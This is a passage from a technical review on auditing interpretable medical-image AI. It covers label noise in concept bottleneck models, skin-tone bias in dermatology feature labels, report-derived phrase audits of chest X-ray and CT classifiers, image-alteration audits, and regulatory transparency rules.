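Some features may have no right answer, and dermatologists may just use different thresholds for marking them as present. A model can learn a consistent threshold, so if developers train and test it on one dermatologist's labels, it could match her far more than 82% of the time. It would then disagree with her colleagues about as often as she does.

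Errors on different features may also occur together, for example when a photograph is blurry. A perfect model would then match all six labels more than 31% of the time, though never more than 82%. Since the assumptions can fail in ways that raise or lower the limit, it is only a rough guide to interpreting a score.

### What random errors do in training

If 82% of the training labels are right and the errors follow no pattern, most labels for any given kind of network are right, so a model trained on enough photographs can become more accurate than its labels. Two 2025 papers tested how well this works by adding errors on purpose, though neither used medical images.

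In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) used the bird photographs and a second collection with 50 kinds of animal and 85 features. They flipped each feature label between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability. The table shows the results for birds with independent training. Its kappa column, which isn't from the paper, gives the kappa of two readers who make independent errors at the flip rate on a feature present in half the images.

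| Labels flipped | Corresponding kappa | Feature accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting every feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 0.16 | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 0.04 | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

After the researchers flipped 20% of the feature labels, the model still got 91.6% of the features right, making it more accurate than its labels. But it identified only 50.3% of the birds, down 24 percentage points from before.

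Species accuracy fell so far because the errors in the feature predictions were concentrated in a minority of features. About 23% of the features lost more accuracy than average. At 20% noise, the model predicted those features correctly 66.5% of the time and the rest 99.0% of the time. At 40% noise, the figures were 39.6% and 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential features were all among those 23%.

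Park and colleagues suggest that noise makes it harder to learn rare but informative features. For example, 195 of the 1,011 skin lesion cases in Derm7pt have a blue-white veil, according to *A Novel Perspective for Multi-modal Multi-label Skin Lesion Classification* (2024). Flipping 20% of the veil labels at random would leave 156 correct "present" labels and add about 163 wrong ones, so more than half of the "present" labels would be wrong.

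Interventions became less useful too. At 40% noise, correcting every feature raised species accuracy only to 53.1%, below the 74.3% the model trained on clean labels reached with no corrections. In independent training, the part of the model that computes the species also learns from the flipped labels, so it predicts poorly even when the features are right. The researchers also simulated users who make wrong corrections. Models trained on clean labels lost little accuracy after a few of these, but models trained on flipped labels lost much more. A dermatologist correcting a melanoma model could face both problems, because some of her own labels and some of the model's training labels are wrong.

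Flipping the species labels did much less damage. When Park and colleagues flipped both kinds of label, the result was almost as bad as when they flipped the feature labels alone. They say this is partly because the simple formula that computes the species has little capacity to memorize wrong answers.

Joint training protected the species predictions but not the feature predictions. At 40% noise, a jointly trained model still identified 50.1% of the birds, but its feature accuracy was 57.3%, where chance would give 50%. On the animal photographs, species accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%, while feature accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%. An auditor who checked only species accuracy would see a slightly worse model and miss that its explanations had become almost worthless.

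Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*. They compared ordinary joint training with their own method, which tolerates wrong labels, after flipping 10% to 40% of the feature labels for birds, animals and celebrity faces. Ordinary bottleneck models became significantly less accurate on the birds and faces, and corrections helped them less.

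In a more realistic test, Penaloza and colleagues varied the error rate according to how confident online workers had been in their bird labels. They flipped 10% of the labels with the highest confidence rating, 20% or 30% of those in between, and 40% of those with the lowest. The ordinary bottleneck model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 75.3% without added errors, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. The average AUC for the features fell more clearly, from 0.937 to 0.876.

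They also point to a source of wrong labels unrelated to readers. Developers often crop training images at random to add variety. If a crop removes the corner of a lesion that contains the veil, the cropped image still has the label "present".

### How clinical disagreement differs from random flips

Randomly flipping labels simulates a competent reader who occasionally marks the wrong box. The flips go in both directions and are as likely on a clear image as on a doubtful one. Disagreement between clinicians is more systematic. They often disagree about degree, such as whether a network is typical or atypical, and when one reader has a lower threshold than the others, nearly all the differences go in one direction.

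Park and colleagues also tested less uniform errors. In one test they flipped labels within groups of related features, such as wing colors, and in another an error on one feature also affected the next one on the list. Both did about as much damage as random flips, with slightly lower feature accuracy at the highest noise level. But the errors still didn't depend on how the bird looked in the photograph. The confidence test by Penaloza and colleagues comes closer to including that kind of error, since workers were presumably less confident when a feature was hard to see. They still assume that every species label is right, whereas a clinician's suspicion about the diagnosis can affect the features she records.

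A side experiment by Park and colleagues suggests that consistent labeling errors reduce accuracy less than random ones. They asked ChatGPT to assign the 112 features to each bird species. Its labels agreed with the reference labels only 21.8% of the time, but a model trained on them still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 50.3% when one label in five was flipped at random. This is probably because every photograph of a species received the same labels, so even wrong labels helped the model tell species apart. Such a model can name the right bird while giving reasons that don't match the photograph.

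Experiments with random flips therefore probably exaggerate how much clinical disagreement reduces diagnostic accuracy. They are also a poor guide to how disagreement affects the explanations, because a model can average out random errors but will learn consistent ones.

### Labels that depend on skin tone

*SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used set of feature labels for ordinary photographs of skin disease. The set covers 48 features, including plaques (broad raised areas), scale (flaking skin) and erythema (redness). Most of the photographs (3,230) come from Fitzpatrick 17k, a public collection that records skin type in six categories from very light to very dark.

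Redness is harder to see on dark skin because it contrasts less with the surrounding skin and pigment can mask it. Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026), in *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, tested whether this affects the labels. After removing near-duplicates, they had 2,217 photographs, including 1,176 of light skin (types I and II) and 242 of dark skin (types V and VI).

They compared the two groups with odds ratios. The odds of a label are the probability that a photograph has it divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The odds ratio is the odds for dark skin divided by the odds for light skin, so a value of 1 means no difference between the groups.

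A simple comparison could mislead, because the photographs of dark skin may show different diseases. Li and colleagues therefore fitted this model for each feature:

log-odds of the label = α(disease) + β × D

D is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. Each disease has its own intercept, α, so the comparison is between photographs of the same disease. The model assumes that the odds ratio, e^β, is the same for every disease.

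The odds ratio for erythema on dark skin compared with light skin was 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.23. If the label appears on 80% of the light-skin photographs of a disease, it would appear on about 40% of the dark-skin ones. The pigment features were labelled more often on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 for hyperpigmentation (darker patches) and 4.5 for hypopigmentation (lighter patches). If each appeared on 10% of light-skin photographs, hyperpigmentation would appear on about 41% of dark-skin ones and hypopigmentation on about 33%.

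These results are more convincing because papules (small raised bumps) and scale, which don't depend on color, showed no evidence of a difference. The pattern for the other three features also held when the researchers kept the near-duplicates and when they used a second, independent set of skin-type labels.

Li and colleagues then trained a concept embedding model on the labels and examined its predictions for photographs left out of training. The model received no information about skin type, but its odds ratio for erythema was 0.25. In the example above, 80% on light skin would become 50% on dark skin. The effect looks weaker than in the labels, perhaps partly because the model outputs probabilities. When the researchers converted these to yes-or-no answers, with the same overall share of yes answers as in the labels, the odds ratio was again 0.17.

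A feature score of this kind could pass the usual tests. Developers who score the model against SkinCon's labels would count it as correct when it missed erythema that the label also missed. A clinician reviewing the photograph may not see the redness either, so an intervention wouldn't reliably fix the explanation.

### Can software find the wrong labels?

Developers can run label-error detectors, programs that search a dataset for labels that are probably wrong. Li and colleagues tested three:

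- Confident learning trains a model without a given photograph and flags the photograph's label if the model considers it unlikely.
- A second method follows the model through training and flags labels that it has trouble learning.
- The third flags features for which the model reports little evidence either way.

To score the detectors, the researchers needed a sign of which labels were wrong. They used SkinCAP, a set of dermatologist-checked captions for the same photographs. Of 643 photographs without an erythema label, 188 had a caption that mentioned redness, and the researchers counted these as potential missing labels.

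They also built a baseline that uses only the disease, not the photograph. If 70% of the photographs of a disease have the erythema label, the baseline ranks a photograph of that disease without the label as a likely omission. The table gives the AUC of each method.

| Method | All photographs | Dark skin | Light skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease only | 0.723 | 0.618 | 0.760 |
| Difficulty in training | 0.646 | 0.517 | 0.660 |
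| Confident learning | 0.633 | 0.474 | 0.660 |
| Model's own uncertainty | 0.483 | 0.455 | 0.486 |

All three detectors did worse than the baseline. The overall differences are statistically clear, but some differences within individual skin-tone groups are not, because the groups are small. For hyperpigmentation, no detector clearly beat the baseline.

This is probably because each detector depends on a model trained on the same labels. Confident learning and the training-based method look for labels that differ from the model's predictions. If the model has learned to mark faint redness on dark skin as "absent", its prediction will match a label that wrongly omits the redness. The uncertainty method doesn't compare predictions with labels at all.

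Acting on the detectors' flags could even strengthen the pattern. Confident learning flagged "erythema present" labels about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, so acting on its flags would tend to remove more of these labels on dark skin. It flagged "erythema absent" labels only about half as often on dark skin as on light skin. These differences partly cancelled out in the total number of flags, so an auditor who compared only the totals could easily have overlooked erythema.

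Li and colleagues don't attribute all of these differences to labelling error. The pigment differences may be partly real, because inflammation leaves dark patches more often on darker skin. Pigment changes also stand out more there, and readers may expect them. Erythema is the stronger candidate for a labelling error, but the researchers couldn't confirm the omissions. If SkinCon's labels miss redness on dark skin, captions of photographs labelled "erythema absent" should mention it more often for dark skin than for light. The odds ratio for such mentions was 0.93, with an interval from 0.16 to 1.81, based on only 109 photographs of seven diseases. This result is consistent with either no omissions or a fair number of them.

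The captions are also an imperfect reference. The dermatologists who checked them saw the same photographs, so they may have missed the same signs. They had also proposed diagnoses, and may have mentioned redness because they expected it with the disease, which would favor the disease-only baseline. The odds ratios don't show which photographs are mislabeled. Patients with the same disease may still differ in its stage or treatment. All the results come from one dataset with few photographs of dark skin, and the detector results depend on one model.

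There is therefore strong evidence that the labels vary with skin tone and that the model learned this variation, but weaker evidence that the labels are wrong. The variation alone is a problem for an audit, because if the model's explanation for a patient with dark skin doesn't mention erythema, the auditor can't tell from the photograph and the labels whether the skin isn't inflamed or the redness was too faint to see.

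### How datasets hide disagreement

A single dermatologist with six years' experience labelled each SkinCon photograph, so the pattern Li and colleagues found could be one dermatologist's labelling habit. The main labels can't show whether other dermatologists share it.

In their first check of the labels, Daneshjou and colleagues had another dermatologist review 323 of the photographs with the features already marked. The dermatologist confirmed 1,056 of the 1,082 labels (97.6%). This check could reveal features that the first reader had marked wrongly, but not those the first reader had missed, such as faint redness.

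For the second check, two more dermatologists independently labelled 956 photographs. Their labels agreed with SkinCon's 94% of the time overall and 92% of the time on the Fitzpatrick 17k photographs. These raw percentages include agreement by chance, which can be high when features are rare, as most of the 48 are. If the figures cover all 48, people who marked features at random, at the rates in SkinCon's published counts, would also have agreed about 92% of the time on the Fitzpatrick 17k photographs. It seems unlikely that trained dermatologists did no better than chance, so the percentages may count only some of the labels. In either case, the percentages can't show how reproducible any one feature is.

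Derm7pt gives one value per case for each item on the seven-point checklist. The cases come from an atlas for teaching dermoscopy, and *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders* (2019) calls their diagnoses "ground truth". The pigment network is typical in 381 cases, atypical in 230 and absent in 400. So in 611 of the 1,011 cases, the label depends on telling typical from atypical networks, the distinction that experts in the study by Liopyris and colleagues confused most often. Someone who trains or audits a model with these labels sees the same "atypical" for a textbook example and a borderline one.

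LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans, keeps the separate ratings that up to four radiologists gave each lung nodule, a small round growth. But a developer who wants one label per nodule has to combine those ratings. If two radiologists rate the spikiness of a nodule's edge as 1 out of 5 and two rate it as 5, the average is 3, the same as if all four had chosen 3.

This makes scores for such features hard to interpret. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) reports an average feature AUC of 0.642 for LIDC-IDRI nodules when training with 10% of the feature labels, compared with 0.597 for a standard bottleneck model. The modest result could come from a weak model, too few labels, or ratings that no model could predict. Under the assumptions of the earlier derivation, even a perfect model that answers only yes or no would have an AUC of 0.82 against one reader's labels if kappa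 is 0.42.

Giving every image in a class the same label removes disagreement. Saralajew and colleagues note that taking a majority vote within each bird species erases differences between males and females or between plumages. If most photographs of a species lack a certain wing color, the dataset records that color as absent even for birds that clearly have it. The same would happen in dermatology if developers labeled every melanoma as having an "atypical network". The labels would be perfectly consistent, and a model could score 100% on the feature by recognizing melanoma.

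A majority vote on each image is more defensible, and it improves the labels if readers' errors are independent. If each reader is wrong 18% of the time, a panel of three is wrong about 8% of the time and a panel of five about 4%. A perfect model's score would then rise from 82% to about 92% with three readers and 96% with five. But the panel of five would be unanimous on only about 38% of the photographs, and a dataset that keeps only the result doesn't distinguish a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one. Voting also can't remove an error that most of the panel makes, as would happen if redness on dark skin didn't show in the photograph.

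The higher score doesn't carry over to the clinic, either. The patient's dermatologist checks the explanation by herself, and on these assumptions she would disagree with even a perfect model on about 18% of features. If the vendor truthfully reports that the model matches expert labels 96% of the time, she will find more than four times as many mismatches as she expects. If she had the panel's separate votes, she could see that any two experts disagreed even more often, on about 29% of labels. Without them, she may conclude that either the model or her own judgment is unreliable.

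## What have audits in clinical terms found?

Clinicians have labelled few images with named features, but they have described millions in radiology reports and journal captions. Researchers now use this text to name what a model responds to, without asking anyone to label features. Some have audited models using those names, and others by altering the images.

### How text can name a feature

The usual method trains two neural networks together, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and training brings an image's numbers close to those of its report and far from those of other reports. Afterwards, anyone can type a phrase and measure how close its numbers are to an X-ray's, even if nobody has labelled an X-ray for that phrase. Researchers call this zero-shot recognition.

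A single similarity is hard to interpret, so analysts usually compare two opposite phrases. If s₊ is the X-ray's cosine similarity to "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) and s₋ is its similarity to "no pleural effusion", the score is

P = exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + exp(s₋))

With similarities of 0.30 and 0.20, P is 0.52. Swapping them gives 0.48. Scores calculated this way cluster around 0.5. They can still rank X-rays well, but a score of 0.52 doesn't mean a 52% chance of fluid. A hospital needs a cut-off to turn the score into "present" or "absent", and it still needs some labelled X-rays to choose a good one.

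### A confounder in chest X-rays

*CLEAR* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray model of the same name. The model's two networks were trained on 873,342 pairs of X-rays and reports from 239,091 patients. A language model then split reports into short statements, such as "mild cardiomegaly" (a slightly enlarged heart), to produce a list of 368,294 phrases.

CLEAR compares each new X-ray with every phrase on the list. It multiplies each phrase's meaning vector, a list of 4,096 numbers from another language model, by the phrase's similarity to the X-ray, then adds up the results. A linear classifier can then compute a diagnosis from the sum. An analyst can use the classifier's weights to find the phrases that contribute most to that diagnosis.

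The phrases are useful only if they match the reports. Three radiologists compared 50 of them with their source reports and found none that the language model had invented. But with a sample of only 50, the rate of invented phrases could still be as high as about 6%, or more than 20,000 phrases on the full list.

Han and colleagues also tested how well CLEAR recognizes findings it has no labels for. The table gives AUCs for some of the findings in 7,943 X-rays from a Spanish hospital. CheXzero, an earlier model, learned from reports in much the same way but has no list of phrases.

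| Finding | X-rays with the finding | CLEAR | CheXzero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 376 | 0.966 | 0.965 |
| Lung mass | 42 | 0.941 | 0.883 |
| Enlarged heart | 739 | 0.825 | 0.896 |
| Nodule | 149 | 0.665 | 0.546 |
| Scoliosis | 544 | 0.566 | 0.602 |
| Azygos lobe | 36 | 0.475 | 0.414 |

CLEAR ranks X-rays for fluid almost perfectly, but does no better than chance for an azygos lobe, a harmless variation in the shape of the right lung. A reader who sees both terms in an explanation can't tell from the wording that one is much more reliable.

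The team's main audit concerned enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central chest area that contains the heart and large vessels. They trained a classifier on labels from one American hospital and tested it on 500 X-rays from another, where its AUC was only 0.727. CheXzero had reached an AUC of 0.896 without any labels but fell to 0.728 after training on the same labels as the classifier, which suggests that the labels caused the low scores.

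The phrases with the most weight were mostly about atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. Phrases about atelectasis and fluid also best distinguished the training X-rays with the label from those without it. The classifier had apparently learned to detect a condition that often accompanied the label.

The researchers then kept only the 49,167 phrases about the middle of the chest and refitted the linear classifier. The phrases with the most weight now described a widened mediastinum or an enlarged aorta. The AUC rose to 0.784, still well below the 0.896 that CheXzero reached without the labels. The reported standard deviation of 0.001 covers repeated training runs, not the uncertainty from testing on only 500 patients. The researchers chose this diagnosis because the classifier had done badly on it, so the result doesn't show how often such a correction would help.

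### What the reviewers objected to

Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* shows that the correction experiment was a response to criticism. One reviewer had called CLEAR's interpretability "conceptual rather than actionable". The reviewer also rejected the claim that every prediction was "traceable to specific radiological observations", because similarity between an image and a phrase doesn't show that the finding is present in the image or that it caused the prediction.

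Han and colleagues accepted the second point and revised their claim. They now say that predictions break down into weighted contributions from phrases, and acknowledge that CLEAR doesn't verify whether a phrase matches a finding at a particular location in the image. The paper's title still includes "auditable", but the word has a narrower meaning there than passing the presence, use and sufficiency checks.

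The reviewer also warned that reports can contain biases and that some phrases might reflect artifacts, such as position markers on the X-ray. To test this, three radiologists rated the ten most important phrases for each of 13 labels. On average, they judged 89.8% of the phrases directly relevant to the diagnosis and 10.2% to be genuine findings that weren't specific to it. They rated none as artifacts, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.749. For enlarged cardiomediastinum, they judged 80% of the phrases non-specific, which supports the team's explanation of the problem.

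These ratings are weaker evidence against shortcuts than they look. The radiologists judged whether each phrase suited a diagnosis, not whether it was true of any X-ray. The phrases also come from reports, where radiologists have little reason to mention a position marker. If a classifier relied on such a marker, the analysis could show this only through medical phrases that happened to be associated with it.

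Han and colleagues also built a concept bottleneck model, and some of the phrases they selected for it would fail a presence check simply because a radiologist couldn't confirm them from a single X-ray. One is "Severe pulmonary edema worsened", which describes a change over time. Another is "Right apical pneumothorax reduced with chest tube in place". An X-ray could score highly on this because of either the collapsed lung or the tube, so the phrase could hide the same shortcut as in the pneumothorax classifiers that relied on chest drains.

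### Features from medical journals

Skin photographs seldom come with a report, so an earlier dermatology model, MONET, was trained on the medical literature instead. *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature* (2024) introduced MONET and tested its feature scores against dermatologists' labels. Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) write in *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations* that MONET's 105,550 image-text pairs were enough to support audits of both datasets and models.

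CLEAR uses one of MONET's audit methods. The analyst groups test images by general appearance, using a network unrelated to the model under audit so that the groups don't reflect that model's biases. The analyst then finds the group with the most errors and looks for features that are unusually common in it. For pneumonia, this method identified interstitial patterns (changes in the lung's supporting tissue) and atelectasis in part of the left lung.

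An analyst could look for rulers in skin photographs in the same way, by typing "ruler". She would not have to label rulers herself, but the search would work only if enough captions mentioned them for the model to learn what a ruler looks like.

Nie, He and colleagues (2025) used far more text in *An Explainable Biomedical Foundation Model via Large-Scale Concept-Enhanced Vision-Language Pre-training*. They took 23 million images and captions from scientific articles, identified standard medical terms in the captions, and trained a model called ConceptCLIP to match those terms with image regions. On named features in skin photographs, pathology slides, breast ultrasound and chest CT, it scored on average 10.9% and 10.4% higher than two earlier models. These are relative gains, so they don't show whether the scores are good enough for an audit. For example, a 10% gain could raise an AUC from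 0.55 to 0.61 or from 0.80 to 0.88.

Nie and colleagues also found that the features associated with a disease can depend on which images are used. In one collection, the leading features for pneumonia were consolidation, infiltrates, atelectasis and effusion. After they added images from other hospitals, general opacities replaced effusion, and the list came closer to the one radiologists gave. An audit that uses images from a single hospital may therefore reflect that hospital's patients as much as the disease.

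### One phrase for twenty diagnoses

Wu and colleagues extended CLEAR's method to CT scans in August 2026. They were suspicious partly because an earlier hip-fracture classifier's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 once researchers matched patients on personal and hospital variables. They trained a model on scans and reports from 38,317 patients and extracted 376,194 phrases. Then they fitted linear classifiers for 221 diagnoses that hospitals had recorded for patients with CT scans of the lung arteries.

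To audit a classifier, they computed w · v for each phrase, where w is the classifier's weight vector and v is the phrase's direction. The gradient of a linear classifier is w, so this is the same as TCAV's sensitivity, except that the direction comes from a phrase instead of example images.

The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.709, but many seemed to depend on the same few findings. Only 97 different phrases ranked first across the 221 diagnoses. A phrase about calcified deposits in the aorta and coronary arteries ranked first for 20 diagnoses, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder. A phrase about widened bile ducts ranked first for 15, including ventilator dependence.

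Age may explain the first group. Older patients have more calcium in their arteries and more osteoporosis, so a classifier could rank patients fairly well without using any sign of bone loss. Wu and colleagues suggest that acute illness and earlier treatment may explain other shared phrases. By contrast, all ten leading phrases for bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways) and for pneumonia described the condition itself or something related to it.

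The team then restricted the phrases for 86 diagnoses to those that fitted written clinical rules, and refitted the classifiers. The average AUC was 0.751, compared with 0.741 for the full list. AUC rose for 55 diagnoses and fell for 31. Using only medically sensible phrases therefore led to little or no loss of accuracy.

It is less certain that the restriction removed the other information. The model reduces each scan to 768 numbers and calculates every phrase similarity from them. In principle, the similarities to 768 sufficiently different phrases are enough to reconstruct those numbers. The median restricted list had 1,744 phrases, and CLEAR's list for the middle of the chest had 49,167. A classifier restricted to phrases about pneumonia could therefore still detect calcified arteries through small differences in the phrases' scores, which would be a form of leakage.

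The result for hypovolemia (low blood volume) is more convincing because the AUC rose from 0.708 to 0.730 even with a list of only 56 phrases, too few to retain all 768 numbers.

The audit also describes each classifier as a whole, because Wu and colleagues' ranking leaves out how similar each phrase is to a particular patient's scan. A phrase's contribution to one patient's result is w · v multiplied by that similarity. If w · v is 0.5, a similarity of 0.30 contributes 0.15, but a similarity of 0.02 contributes only 0.01. Wu and colleagues say the audit doesn't show that a confounder affected any individual patient's result, or that the restriction removed one.

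### Why do some features fail?

Features named from text did much worse in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, another study from August 2026. It tested two models trained on images and reports, Mammo-CLIP for mammograms and CT-CLIP for chest CT. The features were properties of individual tumors, such as the shape and margin of a breast mass or the spikiness of a lung nodule. The features' AUCs averaged around 0.50, no better than guessing.

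The features could be learned to some extent. When the researchers trained ordinary bottleneck models with feature labels for 10% of patients, average AUCs were 0.619 for breast masses and 0.650 for breast calcifications. Their own method raised these to 0.741 and 0.787, though it helped less with lung nodules. The method also uses the typical frequency of each feature in benign and malignant cases, so some of the improvement could come from inferring features from signs of malignancy, much as the bird models inferred features from the species.

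CT-CLIP has some ability to detect chest findings, with an average AUC of 0.727 across 18 of them in tests by Wu and colleagues. The type of feature seems to matter more than the model's overall quality. Fluid or consolidation can fill much of a lung, while spikiness depends on a few millimeters at a nodule's edge. In Wu and colleagues' own model, the score for consolidation rose with the volume of affected lung, with a correlation of 0.58, compared with 0.17 for nodules.

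What a model learns also depends on the report text. Reports usually mention fluid, but they may mention a nodule without describing its edge, and a model can't learn to recognize spikiness from reports that seldom describe it.

The studies also used different reference standards. In the nodule study, radiologists had rated the features on the scans, whereas Wu and colleagues extracted the labels for one of their main test collections from reports. If both the training text and the test labels come from reports, a model can score well partly by learning what radiologists tend to write. This can't explain all of CLEAR's success, because it had an AUC of 0.904 for pleural effusion on Vietnamese X-rays that radiologists had labelled directly. Its AUC for calcification on those X-rays was only 0.617.

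The analyst's choices also affect the result. Han and colleagues compared four language models as sources of meaning vectors, and average AUCs on 200 X-rays ranged from 0.607 to 0.789. Rewording "present" and "absent" changed the average AUC by at most 0.029 with the best model, but by up to 0.121 with another.

### Do reports remove disagreement between readers?

A report also reflects the judgement of the clinician who read the image. Dermatologists with different thresholds for "atypical" will apply the word differently in captions as well as on a labelling form. If most writers overlook redness on dark skin, a model trained on their text will miss it too.

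Reports can also leave features out, whereas readers filling in a labelling form answer a question about every feature. If a report doesn't mention a nodule, there may have been none, or the radiologist may have missed it or thought it unimportant. Radiologists often know why a doctor ordered the scan, so the suspected diagnosis can influence what they look for and write down.

Using text removes the work of labelling features, but it also makes disagreement between readers harder to measure, because most scans have only one report. The kappa of 0.749 in the CLEAR study measures agreement on whether phrases suit a diagnosis, not how often two radiologists would agree that a phrase is true of a particular X-ray.

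### Changing the image

Another approach starts with the image, and clinicians name the features afterwards. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from lesions that resemble them. They trained generative models to alter a skin image just enough to change a classifier's output. Dermatologists then compared the versions and described the differences.

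The classifiers responded to some signs that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. But they also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the color balance of the photograph, neither of which should determine whether a lesion is classified as melanoma.

Altering an image with a generative model tests which features a classifier uses more directly than ranking phrases does, because the image changes and the classifier stays the same. It can also reveal a sign that nobody had thought to list. But one alteration may change several features at once. If the generative model makes a pigment network more irregular and the skin around it pinker, the classifier's new output doesn't show which change mattered. Dermatologists name the changes, and they often disagree about whether a network is atypical. An auditor would need to know how often they described the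 same pair of images in the same way.

*ConceptSMILE* changes images more crudely, by blacking out parts of them. It uses 40 retinal photographs to audit two systems that score three features: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. One system uses MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images. The other uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to check whether each feature is present.

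They divided each photograph into about seven regions and blacked out different combinations of them to make 50 altered versions. For each version k, they measured the shift in a feature's score:

Δ(k) = y(0) − y(k)

Here y(0) is the score for the original photograph and y(k) is the score for the altered one. If the lesion score falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the shift is 0.5. Each version also gets a weight,

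w(k) = exp(−d(k)² / σ²)

where d(k) is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Lightly altered versions therefore count more. Finally, the researchers fitted a local surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the shift from the regions that are blacked out. It estimates which regions matter most to the feature's score in that photograph.

They judged the results by five criteria. The ranges in the table cover four collections of photographs, and the fidelity figures are averages.

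| Criterion | What it measures | MedSAM | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution accuracy | Whether the important regions contain the feature (AUC) | Vessels 0.585–0.908, lesions 0.182–0.373 | Unclear |
| Fidelity | How well the surrogate predicts the shifts (R²) | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Faithfulness | Whether hiding more of the feature causes a larger shift (correlation) | Vessels 0.14–0.51, lesions 0.45–0.66 | Vessels 0.57–0.70, lesions 0.18–0.43 |
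| Stability | How much the explanation stays the same after adding a date to the photograph (1 is identical) | Optic disc 0.96–0.98, lesions 0.43–0.60 | Optic disc 0.43–0.67, lesions 0.98–1.00 |
| Consistency | Variation in importance scores between repeated runs (standard deviation) | At most 0.010 | At most 0.017 |

Neither system was better on every criterion. MedSAM's shifts were easier to predict, but a date in the photograph changed its lesion explanations much more. MedSAM's AUCs for lesions were below 0.5 in all four collections, so the regions that most affected the lesion score tended not to contain lesions. The vision-language model's attribution results are unclear because six accuracy values for one collection match the fidelity values for another to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

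The test is also too coarse for many clinical features. A microaneurysm fills a tiny part of one region, so hiding that region also hides much of the retina around the microaneurysm. The researchers acknowledge that black patches may not resemble any realistic change in an eye.

They also say that their results don't prove that a feature caused the model's output, and that they haven't tested whether the explanations help ophthalmologists. They tried to include Gemini, but their repeated queries seemed to trigger Google's usage restrictions. An outside auditor could have the same problem with any commercial model.

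### Which checks did the audits perform?

| Audit | Presence | Use | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues (CLEAR) | Yes, for findings with test labels | Partly, by ranking phrases and refitting the classifier | No |
| MONET | Yes, against dermatologists' labels | Partly, by finding features that are common among errors | No |
| Wu and colleagues | Yes, for findings with test labels | Partly, for whole classifiers but not for single patients | No |
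| *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* | Yes, with results near chance for features named from text | Partly, by correcting features | No |
| DeGrave and colleagues | No | Yes, by altering the image | Partly, by revealing unlisted signs |
| *ConceptSMILE* | Partly, by checking where the important regions are | Only from image to feature score | No |

The presence checks covered whole collections of images, so they show how reliable a feature name is on average. A clinician would still have to check whether the feature is in her patient's image.

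Refitting a classifier, as in the CLEAR and CT studies, is only a partial use check because it produces a new classifier. It shows that a different choice of phrases can work, but not exactly what the old classifier depended on.

*Less Annotation, More Interpretation* kept the diagnostic part of its bottleneck model fixed and corrected wrong features. This raised the AUC from 0.764 to 0.903 for lung nodules, but only from 0.825 to 0.836 for breast masses. The nodule result may overstate the benefit, because the same group of radiologists rated both the features and the malignancy used as the reference standard.

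CLEAR computes the diagnosis only from phrase scores, but this doesn't guarantee that it passes the sufficiency check, because the scores can carry everything in the image's 768 numbers, including information that no phrase describes. The simple test of finding two patients with the same listed features but different outputs doesn't work here, because two X-rays are unlikely to match on all 368,294 scores.

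### What do regulators require?

The EU AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations and describe any capabilities that help explain its output. Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, guard against relying on it too readily, and override it.

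These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

Neither article requires named-feature explanations or any of the three checks. A provider could argue that the line "atypical pigment network present" helps a dermatologist interpret the output, even if nobody has tested whether the model used that feature.

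Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published joint guidance in 2024, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. It advises manufacturers to tell users about a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, when available, the logic behind its output. It isn't legally binding and doesn't set a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

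None of these texts specifically calls for reporting how far readers agree on the features in an explanation. The AI Act requires technical documentation to describe labelling procedures where relevant, but that documentation is for authorities, and the description needn't include a kappa. A vendor could therefore report how well its model matches a panel's feature labels without saying how often the panel's members disagreed.

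## Do named features help clinicians catch a model's errors?

If the dermatologist sees no atypical pigment network in the photograph, she has a reason to doubt the model's prediction that melanoma is likely. But if the lesion is a Spitz nevus with an atypical pigment network, the explanation gives her another reason to accept a wrong diagnosis.

Researchers use reader studies, in which people diagnose images with and without explanations, to test which effect is stronger. These studies can measure whether clinicians find an explanation useful or prefer it to another kind (liking), how much they say they rely on the model (trust), how often their final diagnosis is right (accuracy), and how often they reject the model's output when it is wrong (error detection).

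Accuracy can rise while error detection gets worse. When there are only two possible diagnoses,

accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × (1 − w)

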